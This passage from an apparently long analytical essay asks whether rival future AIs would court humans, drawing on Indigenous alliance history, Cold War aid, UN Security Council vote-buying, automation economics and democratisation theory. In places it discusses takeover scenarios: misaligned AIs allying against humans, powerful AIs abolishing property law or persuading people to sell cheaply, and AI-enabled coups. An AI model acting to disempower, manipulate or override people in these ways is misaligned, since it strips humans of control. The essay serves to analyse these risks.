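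The Proclamation gave less protection than it seemed to, because Britain couldn't stop its own colonists from crossing the line. When the colonists rebelled in the 1770s, both sides began recruiting Indigenous allies again, and the confederacy split. Most of the Oneida and the Tuscarora, who had joined as a sixth nation in the 1720s, backed the Americans, while the Mohawk leader Joseph Brant fought for Britain. Brant's warriors were still winning battles in the war's last years, and *The American Revolution in Indian Country* (Calloway 1995) describes the nations as formidable at its end. Yet the peace treaty of 1783 gave their land to the United States without mentioning them.

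The nations of the Ohio country fought on. In 1791 they killed 647 American soldiers in one battle, while about 50 of their own were killed or wounded. Britain, which still held forts nearby, advised them but refused to send troops. After an American army defeated them in 1794, British commanders refused to help the retreating warriors, and Britain agreed that year to hand over the forts. Britain courted the same nations again in the War of 1812, when the idea of an Indigenous state was again under discussion. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Indigenous Title and the War of 1812* concludes that both governments then found it more convenient to ignore Indigenous title to the land.

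The US National Park Service's *Erosion of the Middle Ground* treats the treaty that ended the War of 1812 as the end of the "imperial play-off system". British agents kept some influence in the region for nearly another decade, so the change was somewhat more gradual than that. But Warrick (1956), in *The American Indian Policy in the Upper Old Northwest*, also calls 1815 a turning point. According to the National Park Service's *Re-drawing the Line*, the Americans saw little need for military alliances once the British had gone. Large land cessions followed, and then removal, the policy of moving whole nations west of the Mississippi.

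Even then the nations weren't powerless. Tran reports Nichols's finding that the American government was too weak in the Great Lakes region to remove people by force alone, so it relied on fraud, economic pressure and large annual payments. That let Indigenous leaders delay and ask for more. Perhaps half of the region's Indigenous people had stayed or returned by 1870.

### Aid during and after the Cold War

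During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were both willing to pay the governments of poor countries, mostly for their loyalty. Brookings' *Not your parents' foreign aid* notes that donors often gave aid to strategically important states with little regard to whether it helped people there. It quotes the aid expert Steven Radelet, who said that nobody thought Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, was using aid in the 1980s "to vaccinate children or train teachers".

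Lee (2022) argues in *Foreign Aid, Development, and US Strategic Interests in the Cold War* that most of the evidence that aid rewarded loyalty comes from the 1970s onward. Before then, he finds, the United States tried to develop its allies' economies because it wanted them strong enough to resist Communism. A patron has more reason to give lasting help when it needs a strong ally than when it needs only a friendly government, whose leaders it can simply pay.

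Boschini and Olofsgård (2005), in *Foreign Aid*, studied 17 donor countries from 1970 to 1997 to see whether Cold War rivalry drove aid. During the Cold War, donors gave more aid when the Soviet bloc spent more on its military. In the 1990s that link disappeared. Total development aid fell from $61 billion in 1992 to $52 billion in 1998, according to American Foreign Relations' *Foreign Aid*. Donors may have had other reasons to cut their budgets, but the disappearance of the link with military spending suggests that they had lost an important motive for giving.

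American aid continued after the Cold War, though. *Examining the Goals of US Foreign Assistance in the Post-cold War Period*, which covers 1991 to 1996, finds that security still influenced aid, but in a different way as the balance of power changed, and that governments that abused human rights were now likely to receive less. Some of the old clients had little to show for the earlier money. American Foreign Relations' *Foreign Aid* lists Somalia, Liberia and Zaire among the states that took large amounts of American aid and later collapsed.

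The Cold War record is discouraging for people who hope rival AIs will court them. The superpowers courted governments, and a government could sell its country's loyalty and keep the proceeds. Rival AIs might find it just as convenient to deal with a few officials who control the power stations.

### A seat that lasts two years

The UN Security Council comes close to providing an experiment on what loyalty is worth, which is otherwise hard to measure. The council has 15 seats. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States hold five of them permanently, and each can veto a resolution. The other ten rotate, with five countries replaced every year. A resolution needs nine votes. A country can't run again immediately after its two-year term, so it loses its vote on a date unrelated to its behaviour.

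In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) compared the aid developing countries received while on the council with what the same countries received at other times. Using data on American aid from 1946 to 2001, and adjusting for yearly changes in overall aid and for regional trends, they found that this aid rose by 59% when a country was on the council. The average country in the data received about $26 million a year in 1996 prices, so a rise of that size would be worth roughly $16 million, a modest sum for the United States.

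Aid rose more when the votes mattered more. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years into three groups by the number of *New York Times* articles that mentioned the Security Council. In the quietest years, members received essentially nothing extra. In the busiest years, their American aid rose by nearly 170%. Countries start campaigning for a seat years in advance, so they could hardly have timed their terms to coincide with a crisis. That makes it less likely that some other change in a country, such as better diplomacy, produced both the seat and the money.

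The timing supports the same conclusion. The percentages below are converted from the study's estimates and compare American aid in each year with the country's usual level.

| Year | Change in American aid |
|---|---|
| Year before election | −4% |
| Year of election | +52% |
| First year on the council | +55% |
| Second year on the council | +104% |
| First year after leaving | +22% |
| Second year after leaving | +16% |

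The figures for single years are rough, and the increases after countries left are small enough to be noise. When Kuziemko and Werker pooled the election year and the two years of service, aid was about 73% above normal, compared with 5% in the three years on either side. If membership had raised aid only by drawing attention to a country's poverty, the extra aid would probably have lasted longer, because the country was still poor after it left.

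The threat of losing aid could matter too. The United States cut aid to Yemen after Yemen refused to vote for using force against Iraq in the Gulf War.

By the usual measure of voting power, the Security Council's temporary members had almost no influence to sell. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation using the Shapley–Shubik index that gives each permanent member 19.6% of the power and each temporary member less than 0.2%. The vetoes account for most of that gap. But once all five permanent members support a resolution, it still needs votes from four of the ten temporary members, each of which holds a tenth of the remaining power. Governments may also want more votes than they need, since a war with wide support looks more legitimate.

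A comparison with the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions are generally not binding, suggests that a weaker party's power to decide something matters. In 1986 the US Congress authorised the president to restrict aid to countries that regularly voted against American positions there. According to Devpolicy Blog's *All (geo)politics is local* (2024), a study of the next three years by Kegley and Hook found no association between aid and voting with the United States, before or after the law.

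The basic estimate of a 59% rise in American aid to Security Council members is only just distinguishable from chance, and the corresponding 8% rise in UN aid isn't, although UN aid did rise clearly in the busiest years. The estimates also vary with the method. In an earlier draft, *How Much is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2004) estimated that American economic aid rose 77% in a typical important year. The published paper also counts military aid. It cites a separate reanalysis by Tamura and Kunieda, which reached the same conclusions with different specifications.

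A later study, *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, uses voting records from 1960 to 2015 and argues that the United States pays friendly countries directly but channels favours through the International Monetary Fund when American voters distrust the recipient. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that countries that give more aid are more likely to win seats, so membership is far from random. This is a limited problem for the original study because it follows the same countries over time and relies on when they served.

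A rise in aid doesn't prove that the money bought votes. The United States reportedly promised "rich rewards" to temporary members of the UN Security Council before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the council still didn't authorise it. The study shows how much aid a useful vote can attract from one rich country, but it doesn't test whether competition between donors increases that amount.

### Did the colonisers cooperate?

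In the replies to *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis and a commenter disagreed about whether colonisers had mostly cooperated or mostly fought. The commenter cited the Cherokee, who fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, probably in part because of the allies they chose. Ruthenis asked how often playing both sides had left the colonised better off, though the commenter hadn't claimed that it generally did.

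The commenter is right about how the empires behaved around the Great Lakes while they were still competing. They fought, outbid each other and pulled down each other's buildings. Adelman and Aron's *From Borderlands to Borders* describes something similar in the lower Missouri Valley and around the Rio Grande, where rivalry between empires let Indigenous peoples push colonial powers away from their original plans. But Ruthenis is closer to the truth about how the contests ended. In 1783, 1794 and 1815, the rivals made peace with each other and gave away what their allies had fought for. Britain could do this without conspiring with the Americans beforehand, because it wanted peace more than it wanted to keep its promises.

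It is harder to say whether a nation's own choices made much difference. The Mohawk allowed a fort and lost land sooner than the Onondaga, who allowed none. But the Mohawk lived much closer to Albany, so they might have lost it whatever they chose. The Cherokee example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Removal Act of 1830 chiefly targeted the nations of the Southeast, including the Cherokee.

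Backing the winner did not guarantee good treatment. The Oneida and Tuscarora had supported the American revolutionaries, who no longer needed them after winning the war. According to the Government of Canada's history, the two nations suffered worst when American officials forced the Iroquois onto reservations. Brant had backed the losing side, yet Britain gave his followers a large tract of land in Canada, where 1,800 people settled. Britain still needed its allies, and the governor of Upper Canada hoped that settlements like this one would act as a barrier against an American attack.

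### Comparing these cases with AI

In each of these cases, the weaker party did well while a stronger one needed something from it, and badly soon afterwards. Sometimes the need ended because a rival left, as when France withdrew from North America or the Soviet Union collapsed. The need can also end while rivals remain, as it does when a country's two-year term on the Security Council expires and the United States no longer needs its vote. Most of what the weaker parties received also ran out, such as gunpowder and annual aid, unlike the right to vote that competing elites sometimes extended to poorer people.

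The comparison probably makes people's position look better than it would be against A and B, for two reasons. First, the balance between A and B could shift much faster. The National Park Service says the play-off system lasted nearly two centuries, and even after France left, the western nations had time to organise a war before the British were fully in control. If A overtook B in a few months, people might still be arguing about whether it had happened. Second, the gap in ability could be much wider. The nations destroyed European and American armies, and their leaders could spot a bad deal. Amherst brought trouble on himself by underestimating them. People might have no comparable way to make a much more capable AI regret ending its concessions.

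But people build the rivals, which is an advantage the Haudenosaunee never had. Otreouti had no say in how France or England raised its governors, while people can still decide how to train AI systems, who owns the computers they run on and what rules they compete under. The Security Council may therefore be the better comparison, particularly for AI companies that still operate under human law. A small country on the council has a vote because the UN's founding treaty gives it one, not because its army is worth courting, and five countries are elected to the council every year. Rules like that can give weak parties something to bargain with long after they could have won it by fighting, provided the strong still follow the rules. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq even though it couldn't get the council votes it wanted.

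## How long will AI systems need human workers and buyers?

Most people's leverage comes from employers needing their work and sellers needing their money, rather than from formal rules like the Security Council's. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need is a large part of why institutions serve people at all.

They describe two ways in which people keep an economy working for them. One is deliberate, as when people strike, boycott a company or buy things that match their values. The other is unintended. Consumers in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and consumers can afford it mainly because they are paid for their own work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%.

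If machines can do the work more cheaply, firms that keep human workers will tend to lose out to firms that don't. Most households then stop earning wages and have much less to spend, so companies have less reason to please them. Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that any AI plots against people or that AI abilities improve suddenly. The process could also speed itself up. If students expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer of them will train for it, which gives employers another reason to use AI.

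In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people might be richer than they are now, thanks to shares or state benefits, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. The paper makes a similar case about culture and about the state's dependence on its citizens.

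Every economy so far has needed human workers, so it is hard to test how much of people's present influence comes from being needed. It is plausible, though, that people would lose influence as they became less needed, and rivalry between AIs would probably strengthen this effect. If A and B, the hypothetical future AIs, are competing to expand, each has a reason to replace human workers who slow it down, even while it courts other people for their support.

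### Being useful and being decisive

Suppose a chip factory earns 100 a day and its technicians cost 2 a day. If nobody else can do their work, a strike costs the owner 100 a day, so the technicians could demand far more than 2. Then suppose the owner could rent robots to do the same work for 5 a day. The owner has no reason to rent them while the technicians cost 2, so everyone keeps their job. But a strike would now cost the owner only an extra 3 a day. The technicians therefore lose nearly all their leverage once the robots are available to rent, even though their work is just as useful and no robot has replaced them.

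The best-known argument that people will keep their jobs has the same limitation. It relies on comparative advantage, which a producer has in a task if it gives up less than others do by spending time on it. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, gives the example of an AI that can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's is worth $200. The computing power the AI would need could instead do electrical engineering worth $2,000. Since computing power is limited, it makes sense for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient.

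The AI and the doctor together produce $2,200. If the doctor walked out, the AI would continue the engineering but the patient would go untreated, so output would fall by $200, or about 9%. If the engineering later became worth $20,000, losing the doctor would reduce output by only about 1%. She has a job in both cases, and might well earn more in the richer society. But if A and B both employed human doctors, a strike against A would be much less likely to change which of them won in the second case.

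The argument also requires a limit on AI that doesn't apply to people, such as computing power, which people don't need. If it were easy enough to turn more energy, which people also need, into computing, AI owners might bid up its price until people couldn't afford food. Horses lost out in a similar way when motor vehicles gave horse owners more profitable uses for city land and for the time they had spent on stable work. In an introduction to the reposted piece, its author says many readers took it as a promise of good jobs, when it argued only that they were possible. He now presents it as a case for limiting data centres' use of land and energy. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few tasks but earn only a fraction of today's wages.

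*We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Restrepo (2025), examines where comparative advantage would eventually leave people. It divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. Producing energy and maintaining infrastructure are probably examples. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, can stay fixed while everything else grows.

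Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually be able to do any job with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power will keep growing. From these assumptions, he shows that AI takes on all the bottleneck work. If only people could repair power lines, the number of repairs would stay roughly fixed while the rest of the economy expanded, until the shortage of repairs limited growth. At that point it would be worth using computing power for repairs too, even if people were still doing some of them.

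People can still earn wages in this economy. In Restrepo's model, average pay even ends up higher than it was before AGI. But nobody can earn more than it would cost to do the same work with computers, so labour's share of total income can't exceed

*H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the economy's computing power and *H* is the computing power needed to reproduce all human work. If *Q* equals *H*, workers get at most half of all income. If *Q* is nine times *H*, they get at most a tenth, and if it is 99 times *H*, at most a hundredth.

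Restrepo gives rough estimates of 10²¹ operations a second for the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. By those estimates, eight billion brains together have 80,000 to 8 million times the computers' capacity. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would catch up in roughly 16 to 23 years. This is a crude guide, because a job may need far less computing than a whole brain does and the estimate for the world's computers dates from 2023. Restrepo's model describes where the economy ends up but does not predict when it will get there.

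Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. Fortune (2026) reported this more strongly, as a prediction that most human work won't be automated, because it isn't important enough. In either case, people would keep those jobs because the economy could grow without that work, so they would have little leverage if they refused to do it.

### What people still do in late 2026

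AI probably does a larger share of the work in software than in any other field. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Both figures are the company's own, and it used its own models to produce the second.

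People still choose the research questions and judge the answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that human workers will move towards physical work and checking what AI produces. Companies may be liable for mistakes that nobody caught, so they have a reason to pay for a human check. The paper calls the human advantage in checking provisional, because AI models that simulate the physical world may acquire the intuition that human checkers rely on. Checkers could have leverage over competing AI systems if they approved one system's work and rejected another's, but only if customers or the law required a human check.

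Physical work looks harder to replace quickly. People still build and repair the chip factories, power stations and data centres that every AI company depends on. An AI company that lost its programmers for a month might manage with Claude or something like it, but one that lost its data centre electricians could be in trouble within days. For now, that makes some skilled physical work a more plausible decisive input than most office work. But relatively few people can do this work, so most workers wouldn't share the leverage.

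Robots could change this, although they seem to need a lot of human help first. *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) describes a staffing app that pays people to wear a camera while they work. Robotics companies buy the footage because robots can't learn hand movements from the internet. These workers are selling data that may help to replace them, and one person who refuses to sell changes very little, like a single voter among the 101 in Dal Bó's example.

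AI agents can also hire people directly. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents find workers and pay them for tasks in the physical world. One early listing offered $100 to stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, which described the site as probably a joke. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found 303 active public listings on the site on 20 February. The site claimed 539,000 registered workers at the time, or nearly 1,800 for every listing, although some listings may have been for more than one person.

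Most of the customers don't seem to be AIs. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 task listings collected on 31 May. Nearly all came from RentAHuman, and two competing sites had one listing between them. The sites' labels attributed 676 listings to humans and 72, or about 9%, to agents or bots, though the labels could be wrong and the sample wasn't random. Just under half of the listings required physical action, and more than half had already been cancelled.

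By December, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* was advertising more than 787,000 profiles. If that figure is roughly right, an agent that needs a parcel collected can easily replace a person who asks for too much money. Agents without bodies have some use for people, but that gives people as a group little bargaining power unless they agree on what to charge.

### When other buyers grow faster

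People also have leverage as customers. Suppose their purchases make up 90% of all spending and grow by 3% a year, while purchases made by AI systems make up the other 10% and grow by 30% a year.

| Year | Human spending | AI-run purchasing | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 5 | 104 | 37 | 74% |
| 10 | 121 | 138 | 47% |
| 15 | 140 | 512 | 22% |
| 20 | 163 | 1,900 | 8% |

AI-run purchasing equals human spending after about 9 years, and human spending falls to 10% of the total after about 19. These figures are calculated from assumed growth rates, on which they depend heavily, and are not a forecast. If AI-run purchasing grew by 15% a year instead, it would take about 20 years to equal human spending. In the original case, people would be spending about 75% more after 19 years than at the start, so they might not feel that they had lost anything.

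People's leverage would still have shrunk. Suppose A and B split the AI-run purchasing equally, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of all sales. People could raise A's chance by 90 percentage points at the start by moving all their purchases from B to A, but by only 10 points after 19 years.

An obvious objection to this example is that firms mostly buy things to make something else. An AI company buys chips to run a service, another firm uses the service to design furniture, and eventually a household buys a chair. If AI systems placed every order along the way, the household would still be the reason for all of them. Each sale also produces income, and if people own the AI companies, they receive the profits and can spend them even if nobody has a job. On this view, spending power comes from ownership rather than work, and it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI does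 the purchasing.

The objection is right about most purchases that companies make today, but production may not keep serving households. A company can spend its profits on data centres, use those to earn more profits, and build more data centres. Its owners could ask for dividends instead, but a competitor that reinvested everything would grow faster. Kulveit and colleagues imagine this continuing until nearly all economic activity consists of building and running computers for purposes unrelated to people. If A and B owned property, they would be final buyers too.

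Ownership is also spread much less evenly than work. Wages reach most households, while many own few shares or none. If income moved from wages to profits, total human spending could hold up even as most people lost their influence as customers.

### Would owning the machines be enough?

Patel argues that people will own nearly everything when the first very capable AIs arrive, which matters more if spending power follows ownership. But Millidge argues that owning capital won't keep people in charge, even if the transition is peaceful and the law still protects property.

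Millidge compares people with the landed aristocracy of Europe, who entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and firm control of politics. Within 100 to 200 years they had lost most of their relative power, in some countries without violence. The new wealth was in factories and railways rather than land. Aristocrats could have sold land and invested in industry, but many of the best businesses were new, hard to find, and able to fund their growth mostly from their own profits.

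The landowners also knew much less about industry than about farming. They could charge a tenant farmer nearly everything his land produced beyond what he needed to live on, because they knew roughly what a field would yield. They didn't know what a factory on the same site would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gain. Millidge expects human investors to be in a similar position with AI agents working in industries that people barely understand. The agents would keep part of what they earned and invest it. People might also lose practical control of a company well before they lost ownership, since the AIs running it would know far more about it than its shareholders.

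Millidge calculates that if people lost 1% of their share of the economy to newcomers in each round of investment, they would have half of it left after 69 rounds. At 10% a round, that would take about seven rounds, and Millidge suspects that incumbents have usually lost more than half. The calculation may overstate the speed because it treats all wealth as open to competition in every round. The decline would be slower if old fortunes kept growing as fast as new ones and newcomers gained only through their share of the new wealth. Millidge expects the decline to take decades or even centuries, with most people living much better than they do now.

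One reader objected to the historical comparison, pointing out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that survived, and leaves out the French royals and many more who lost everything. The dispute hardly matters for kingmaking, because a duke's descendants can be very comfortable without deciding anything important, and people could be in the same position after AI.

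A better reply is that people might have loyal AIs to manage their investments. If AIs reliably did what their owners wanted, without being any less competitive, people with 80% of the capital would also have 80% of the managers and workers on their side. An aristocrat whose factory managers all wanted to make him richer might have profited from industrialisation. This reply answers most of Millidge's points, but it depends on AI developers solving alignment first, without any loss of speed.

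Other readers thought Millidge was too optimistic. Powerful AIs that disliked the results of human property law might abolish it, and persuasive AIs could talk people into selling too cheaply. Such sales could happen even if every contract were enforced.

### Paying without choosing

People can also keep their money and let an AI decide where it goes. In the shopping season of late 2026, about one in five shoppers started searching in a tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini, but only about 8% had let an agent buy something for them, a Salesforce manager says in KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*. Salesforce sells shopping agents to retailers, so it has an interest in the subject.

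*Salesforce* (2026), in the Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports that the company also surveyed more than 2,500 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Of those surveyed, 74% said they trusted AI recommendations, but 73% weren't ready to give a personal agent their credit card details. About 11% said they would drop a purchase if an AI assistant advised against it. Among people who already use personal agents, 36% have set up a separate card for the agent.

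Estimates of how much AI affects sales are much less certain. Before the main shopping week in November, TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 could be the biggest shopping week ever seen* (2026) reported Salesforce's forecast that AI agents could account for about a fifth of online sales, or $75.8 billion. According to IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026), the forecast covered sales that AI would influence and relied partly on assumptions about the market. This is a loose measure, since it could count a coat that the buyer had already decided on before asking a chatbot about it. Salesforce claimed that AI had influenced 20% of orders the previous year, worth $67 billion, but TechTarget's *At this juncture, AI's influence on e-commerce is still muddy* (2025) found little outside data to support that claim. Even if both of Salesforce's figures are right, AI's share rose by only about one percentage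 point in a year.

Figures from retail websites conflict as well. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) reports Adobe's finding that Americans who followed a link from an AI service to a shop on Cyber Monday were 72% more likely to buy something than other visitors, up from 17% a year earlier. But etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) reports that in the five days before Cyber Monday, 3.01% of visits from AI services ended in a purchase, compared with 3.82% of all visits, according to the analytics company Quantum Metric. Adobe didn't publish the share of all visits that came from AI, so its figures don't show how much business AI brings in. Nor do they show that AI changed anyone's mind, because people who ask a chatbot about a product may already be closer to buying it.

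AI doesn't yet choose what most people buy. If it starts to, human customers will lose some of their leverage to whoever supplies the assistants. A boycott of A, for example, would depend on assistants telling people which products came from A. And if 11% of shoppers really would give up a purchase on an AI's advice, that could decide a close contest between two sellers.

People have some protection because they can switch assistants. Most respondents in the Salesforce survey said they would stop using one after two or three mistakes. But switching works best against mistakes people can see, such as an order for the wrong size. If an assistant slightly favoured its developer's partners, or products with machine-written descriptions, buyers might not notice, because each purchase could still seem satisfactory.

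### Which inputs might go first

Routine office work and programming will probably stop giving humans leverage first, because substitutes for them already exist. People could next hand over the choice of what to buy, because using an assistant is convenient, although they could take it back while they still control the payments. Research judgment and the checking of AI output may remain sources of leverage for longer. Skilled physical work in power and chip making seems likely to remain one for longer still, and ownership for the longest. But AI that was good at research could speed up robotics, and humans might then lose their leverage in power stations soon after losing it in laboratories.

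The cost and time needed to replace human workers would be a better guide to how much AI systems still need them than the number of people in work, as the chip technicians show. If a power company used machines to keep running through a long strike, its workers would have lost most of their leverage even if they all returned to their jobs. Robots that could build and repair other robots would be a sign that workers were losing leverage more widely, because people could no longer slow the supply of substitutes by refusing to make them. For human spending, the figures to watch would be households' share of GDP and the share of AI companies' profits that reaches human owners.

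AI could replace human workers gradually or suddenly, depending on what had been holding automation back. If AI could already do a job but computing power was scarce, employers would switch over slowly as more became available. If computing power was plentiful and AI suddenly learned the job, they could switch almost at once. Workers might also get little warning from their wages, because their best pay rises might come shortly before they lost most of their bargaining power. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while as AI makes the remaining human work more productive, then collapse before automation is complete.

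## How long will votes, consent and refusal matter?

A worker who loses her job to a machine can no longer strike, but she can still vote. If enough people vote with her, they can tax the machine's owner or block the next data centre. Political power could therefore replace much of the leverage that people lose as workers and buyers. But an election result matters only if soldiers, officials and the losing side act on it.

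Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens largely because they needed people to run the economy, pay taxes and fight. They follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in tracing much of the growth of political rights to this need. Even dictators need police officers, who can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government.

### Whom a ruler has to please

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, sets out selectorate theory, a general account of whom rulers serve. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. It may be nearly half the voters in a democracy or a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship. The theory assumes that leaders mostly want to keep their jobs, so they spend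 what it takes to keep the coalition loyal.

Suppose a ruler has 1,000 to spend. She can build a water system worth 1 to each person in the country, or divide the money among her coalition. If the coalition has 50 members, each gets 20 in cash and prefers that to the water. If it has 5,000, each would get 0.2, so she builds the water system, and people outside the coalition get clean water too. Water becomes the better choice once the coalition has more than 1,000 members.

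The size of the selectorate also matters. A challenger can promise the ruler's supporters a great deal, but once in power he can pick a new coalition from the whole selectorate. If the coalition has 50 places and he fills them at random from a selectorate of 5,000, a supporter who helps him has about a 1% chance of a lasting place. She will probably stay with the ruler, even for modest rewards. If the coalition has 2,500 places, her chance is 50%, and the ruler has to treat her better.

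A vote may be worth little to someone whose support the leader doesn't need. Many dictators hold elections in which nearly every adult can vote, while a small group decides who rules. If AI systems took over the work of the army and the civil service, a country could keep its elections while its winning coalition, the group whose support a leader needs to stay in power, became very small.

Political scientists disagree about how well the theory fits the data. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008) argued that the book's statistical method was faulty and that most of its main results disappeared once they corrected it. Bueno de Mesquita's group answered with new tests that they said supported the theory.

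### Why elites shared the vote

The theory doesn't explain why a small elite would enlarge the group it has to please. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites do so because they fear revolt. Suppose the poor can organise a revolt only in one year out of ten, and a successful one would gain them 3 a year from then on. The rich can pay them off in a dangerous year, but can't credibly promise to keep paying once the danger has passed. If the rich can afford at most 20 in that year, the poor can expect an average of 2 a year and will do better to revolt. Giving the poor the vote gets around this commitment problem, because they can then tax the rich every year and might get 4.

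Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that elites could gain from a wider vote even if nobody threatened them. Suppose only 100 rich people can vote, and politicians have 100 to spend on either cash gifts or a sewer worth 1.2 to every resident. A politician can beat a rival who offers the sewer by giving 51 voters about 1.96 each. The rich then get an average of 1 each, and none of them knows in advance who will be among the 51. If another 100 people get the vote, a politician has to buy 101 voters and can offer only 0.99 each. Offering the sewer now wins, and every rich voter gets 1.2. Lizzeri and Persico apply this to nineteenth-century Britain, where crowded towns needed clean water and sewers, and where political favours declined as the electorate grew.

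Humberto Llavador and Robert Oxoby's *Partisan Competition, Growth, and the Franchise* (2005) comes closer to the case of A and B, the hypothetical future AIs. In their account the elite is divided, for example between landowners and industrialists who want different economic policies. The side in power may give the vote to a group it expects to support its policy. A group can therefore gain the vote because it is useful to one side against the other, even if it can't threaten anyone.

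Britain's Reform Act of 1867 fits this account fairly well. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives helped defeat a modest Liberal bill in 1866, then passed a bolder one the next year that roughly doubled the electorate. But fear of unrest may also have played a part, since a crowd demanding reform had broken into Hyde Park in 1866. The new voters kept the vote even though Disraeli's party lost the next election.

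Votes for women are better evidence, because few politicians expected women to start an armed uprising. Dawn Teele argues in *Forging the Franchise* (2018) that politicians gave women the vote when elections were close, they hoped to gain from it, and a strong movement was demanding it. Adam Przeworski compares suffrage reforms around the world in *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) and concludes that poorer men mostly got the vote by threatening revolution, and that parties later extended it to women to compete with each other.

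Women's success in gaining the vote is encouraging for people who could never defeat AI system A or B by force. But the men who decided depended on women, who lived in their households and did a large share of the work in every country that gave women the vote.

The Republicans who controlled Congress gave Black men in the American South the vote in 1867, partly because the party needed loyal voters there. By the end of the century the Republicans could win national elections without the South, and they did little when southern states introduced poll taxes and literacy tests. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. The Constitution still guaranteed their right to vote, but no powerful party had enough reason to enforce it.

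### When the money comes from elsewhere

Some governments already get most of their money without taxing their citizens much. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them rely on oil. Kulveit and colleagues use them as a warning, because such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and leading families while ordinary people have little influence over it.

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for income. Kevin Tsui's *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) looked at when countries discovered their oil and estimated that finding 100 billion barrels left a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its expected level three decades later. However, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general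 tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The evidence better supports the idea that oil helps existing autocrats stay in power than the idea that it destroys established democracies.

AI could weaken citizens' position more than oil has, because oil-rich governments still need human soldiers and officials. Another difference is that oil revenue often goes straight to the government, while AI profits would go first to the companies. Suppose a government raises 90% of its revenue from households and 10% from two AI companies that pay equally. If a tenth of households refused to pay, it would lose 9% of its revenue. If households provided only 10% and the companies 90%, it would lose 1% from the same protest, but 45% if either company moved abroad.

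AI companies might even gain the power to strike that workers lose. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, suggests that a very concentrated AI industry could cut off a country's access to its systems, which would be equivalent to a national strike. He also expects that once elites no longer depend on the rest of the population, they will have less reason to pay for public education or for a basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI. Carvalho calls this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and says AI progress may turn out to be slower.

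In *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), Ben Garfinkel notes that states have existed for thousands of years and that nearly all of them were undemocratic until the last two centuries. Democracy spread at about the same time as industry, so it may depend on features of industrial economies that automation would remove. Garfinkel doesn't claim to know which features matter most, but he thinks we need more evidence than democracy's current existence to conclude that such a recent and unusual form of government will last.

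The theory about fear of revolt gives one reason to share his worry. Suppose democracy costs the elite 30 in taxes, while ruling by force would cost it 40 in soldiers' pay and lost work, so it accepts democracy. If most people then lose their wages and vote for larger payments, democracy might cost the elite 60. Machines that do the work and guard the streets might cut the cost of ruling by force to 10. Automation would then give the elite two reasons to prefer repression, because it makes democracy more expensive and force cheaper.

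But a divided elite might still need public support. If the owners of one AI system wanted to seize the state, the owners of a rival system would have good reason to defend elections, and voters would be useful allies. A government facing companies richer than itself might also want the public behind it. These rivalries could preserve some human influence for a while, but only if public support still affected who won.

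### Orders that nobody refuses

People who carry out a ruler's orders have leverage because they can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what would happen if machines carried out the orders instead. A head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company could then try to seize power without persuading thousands of people to help.

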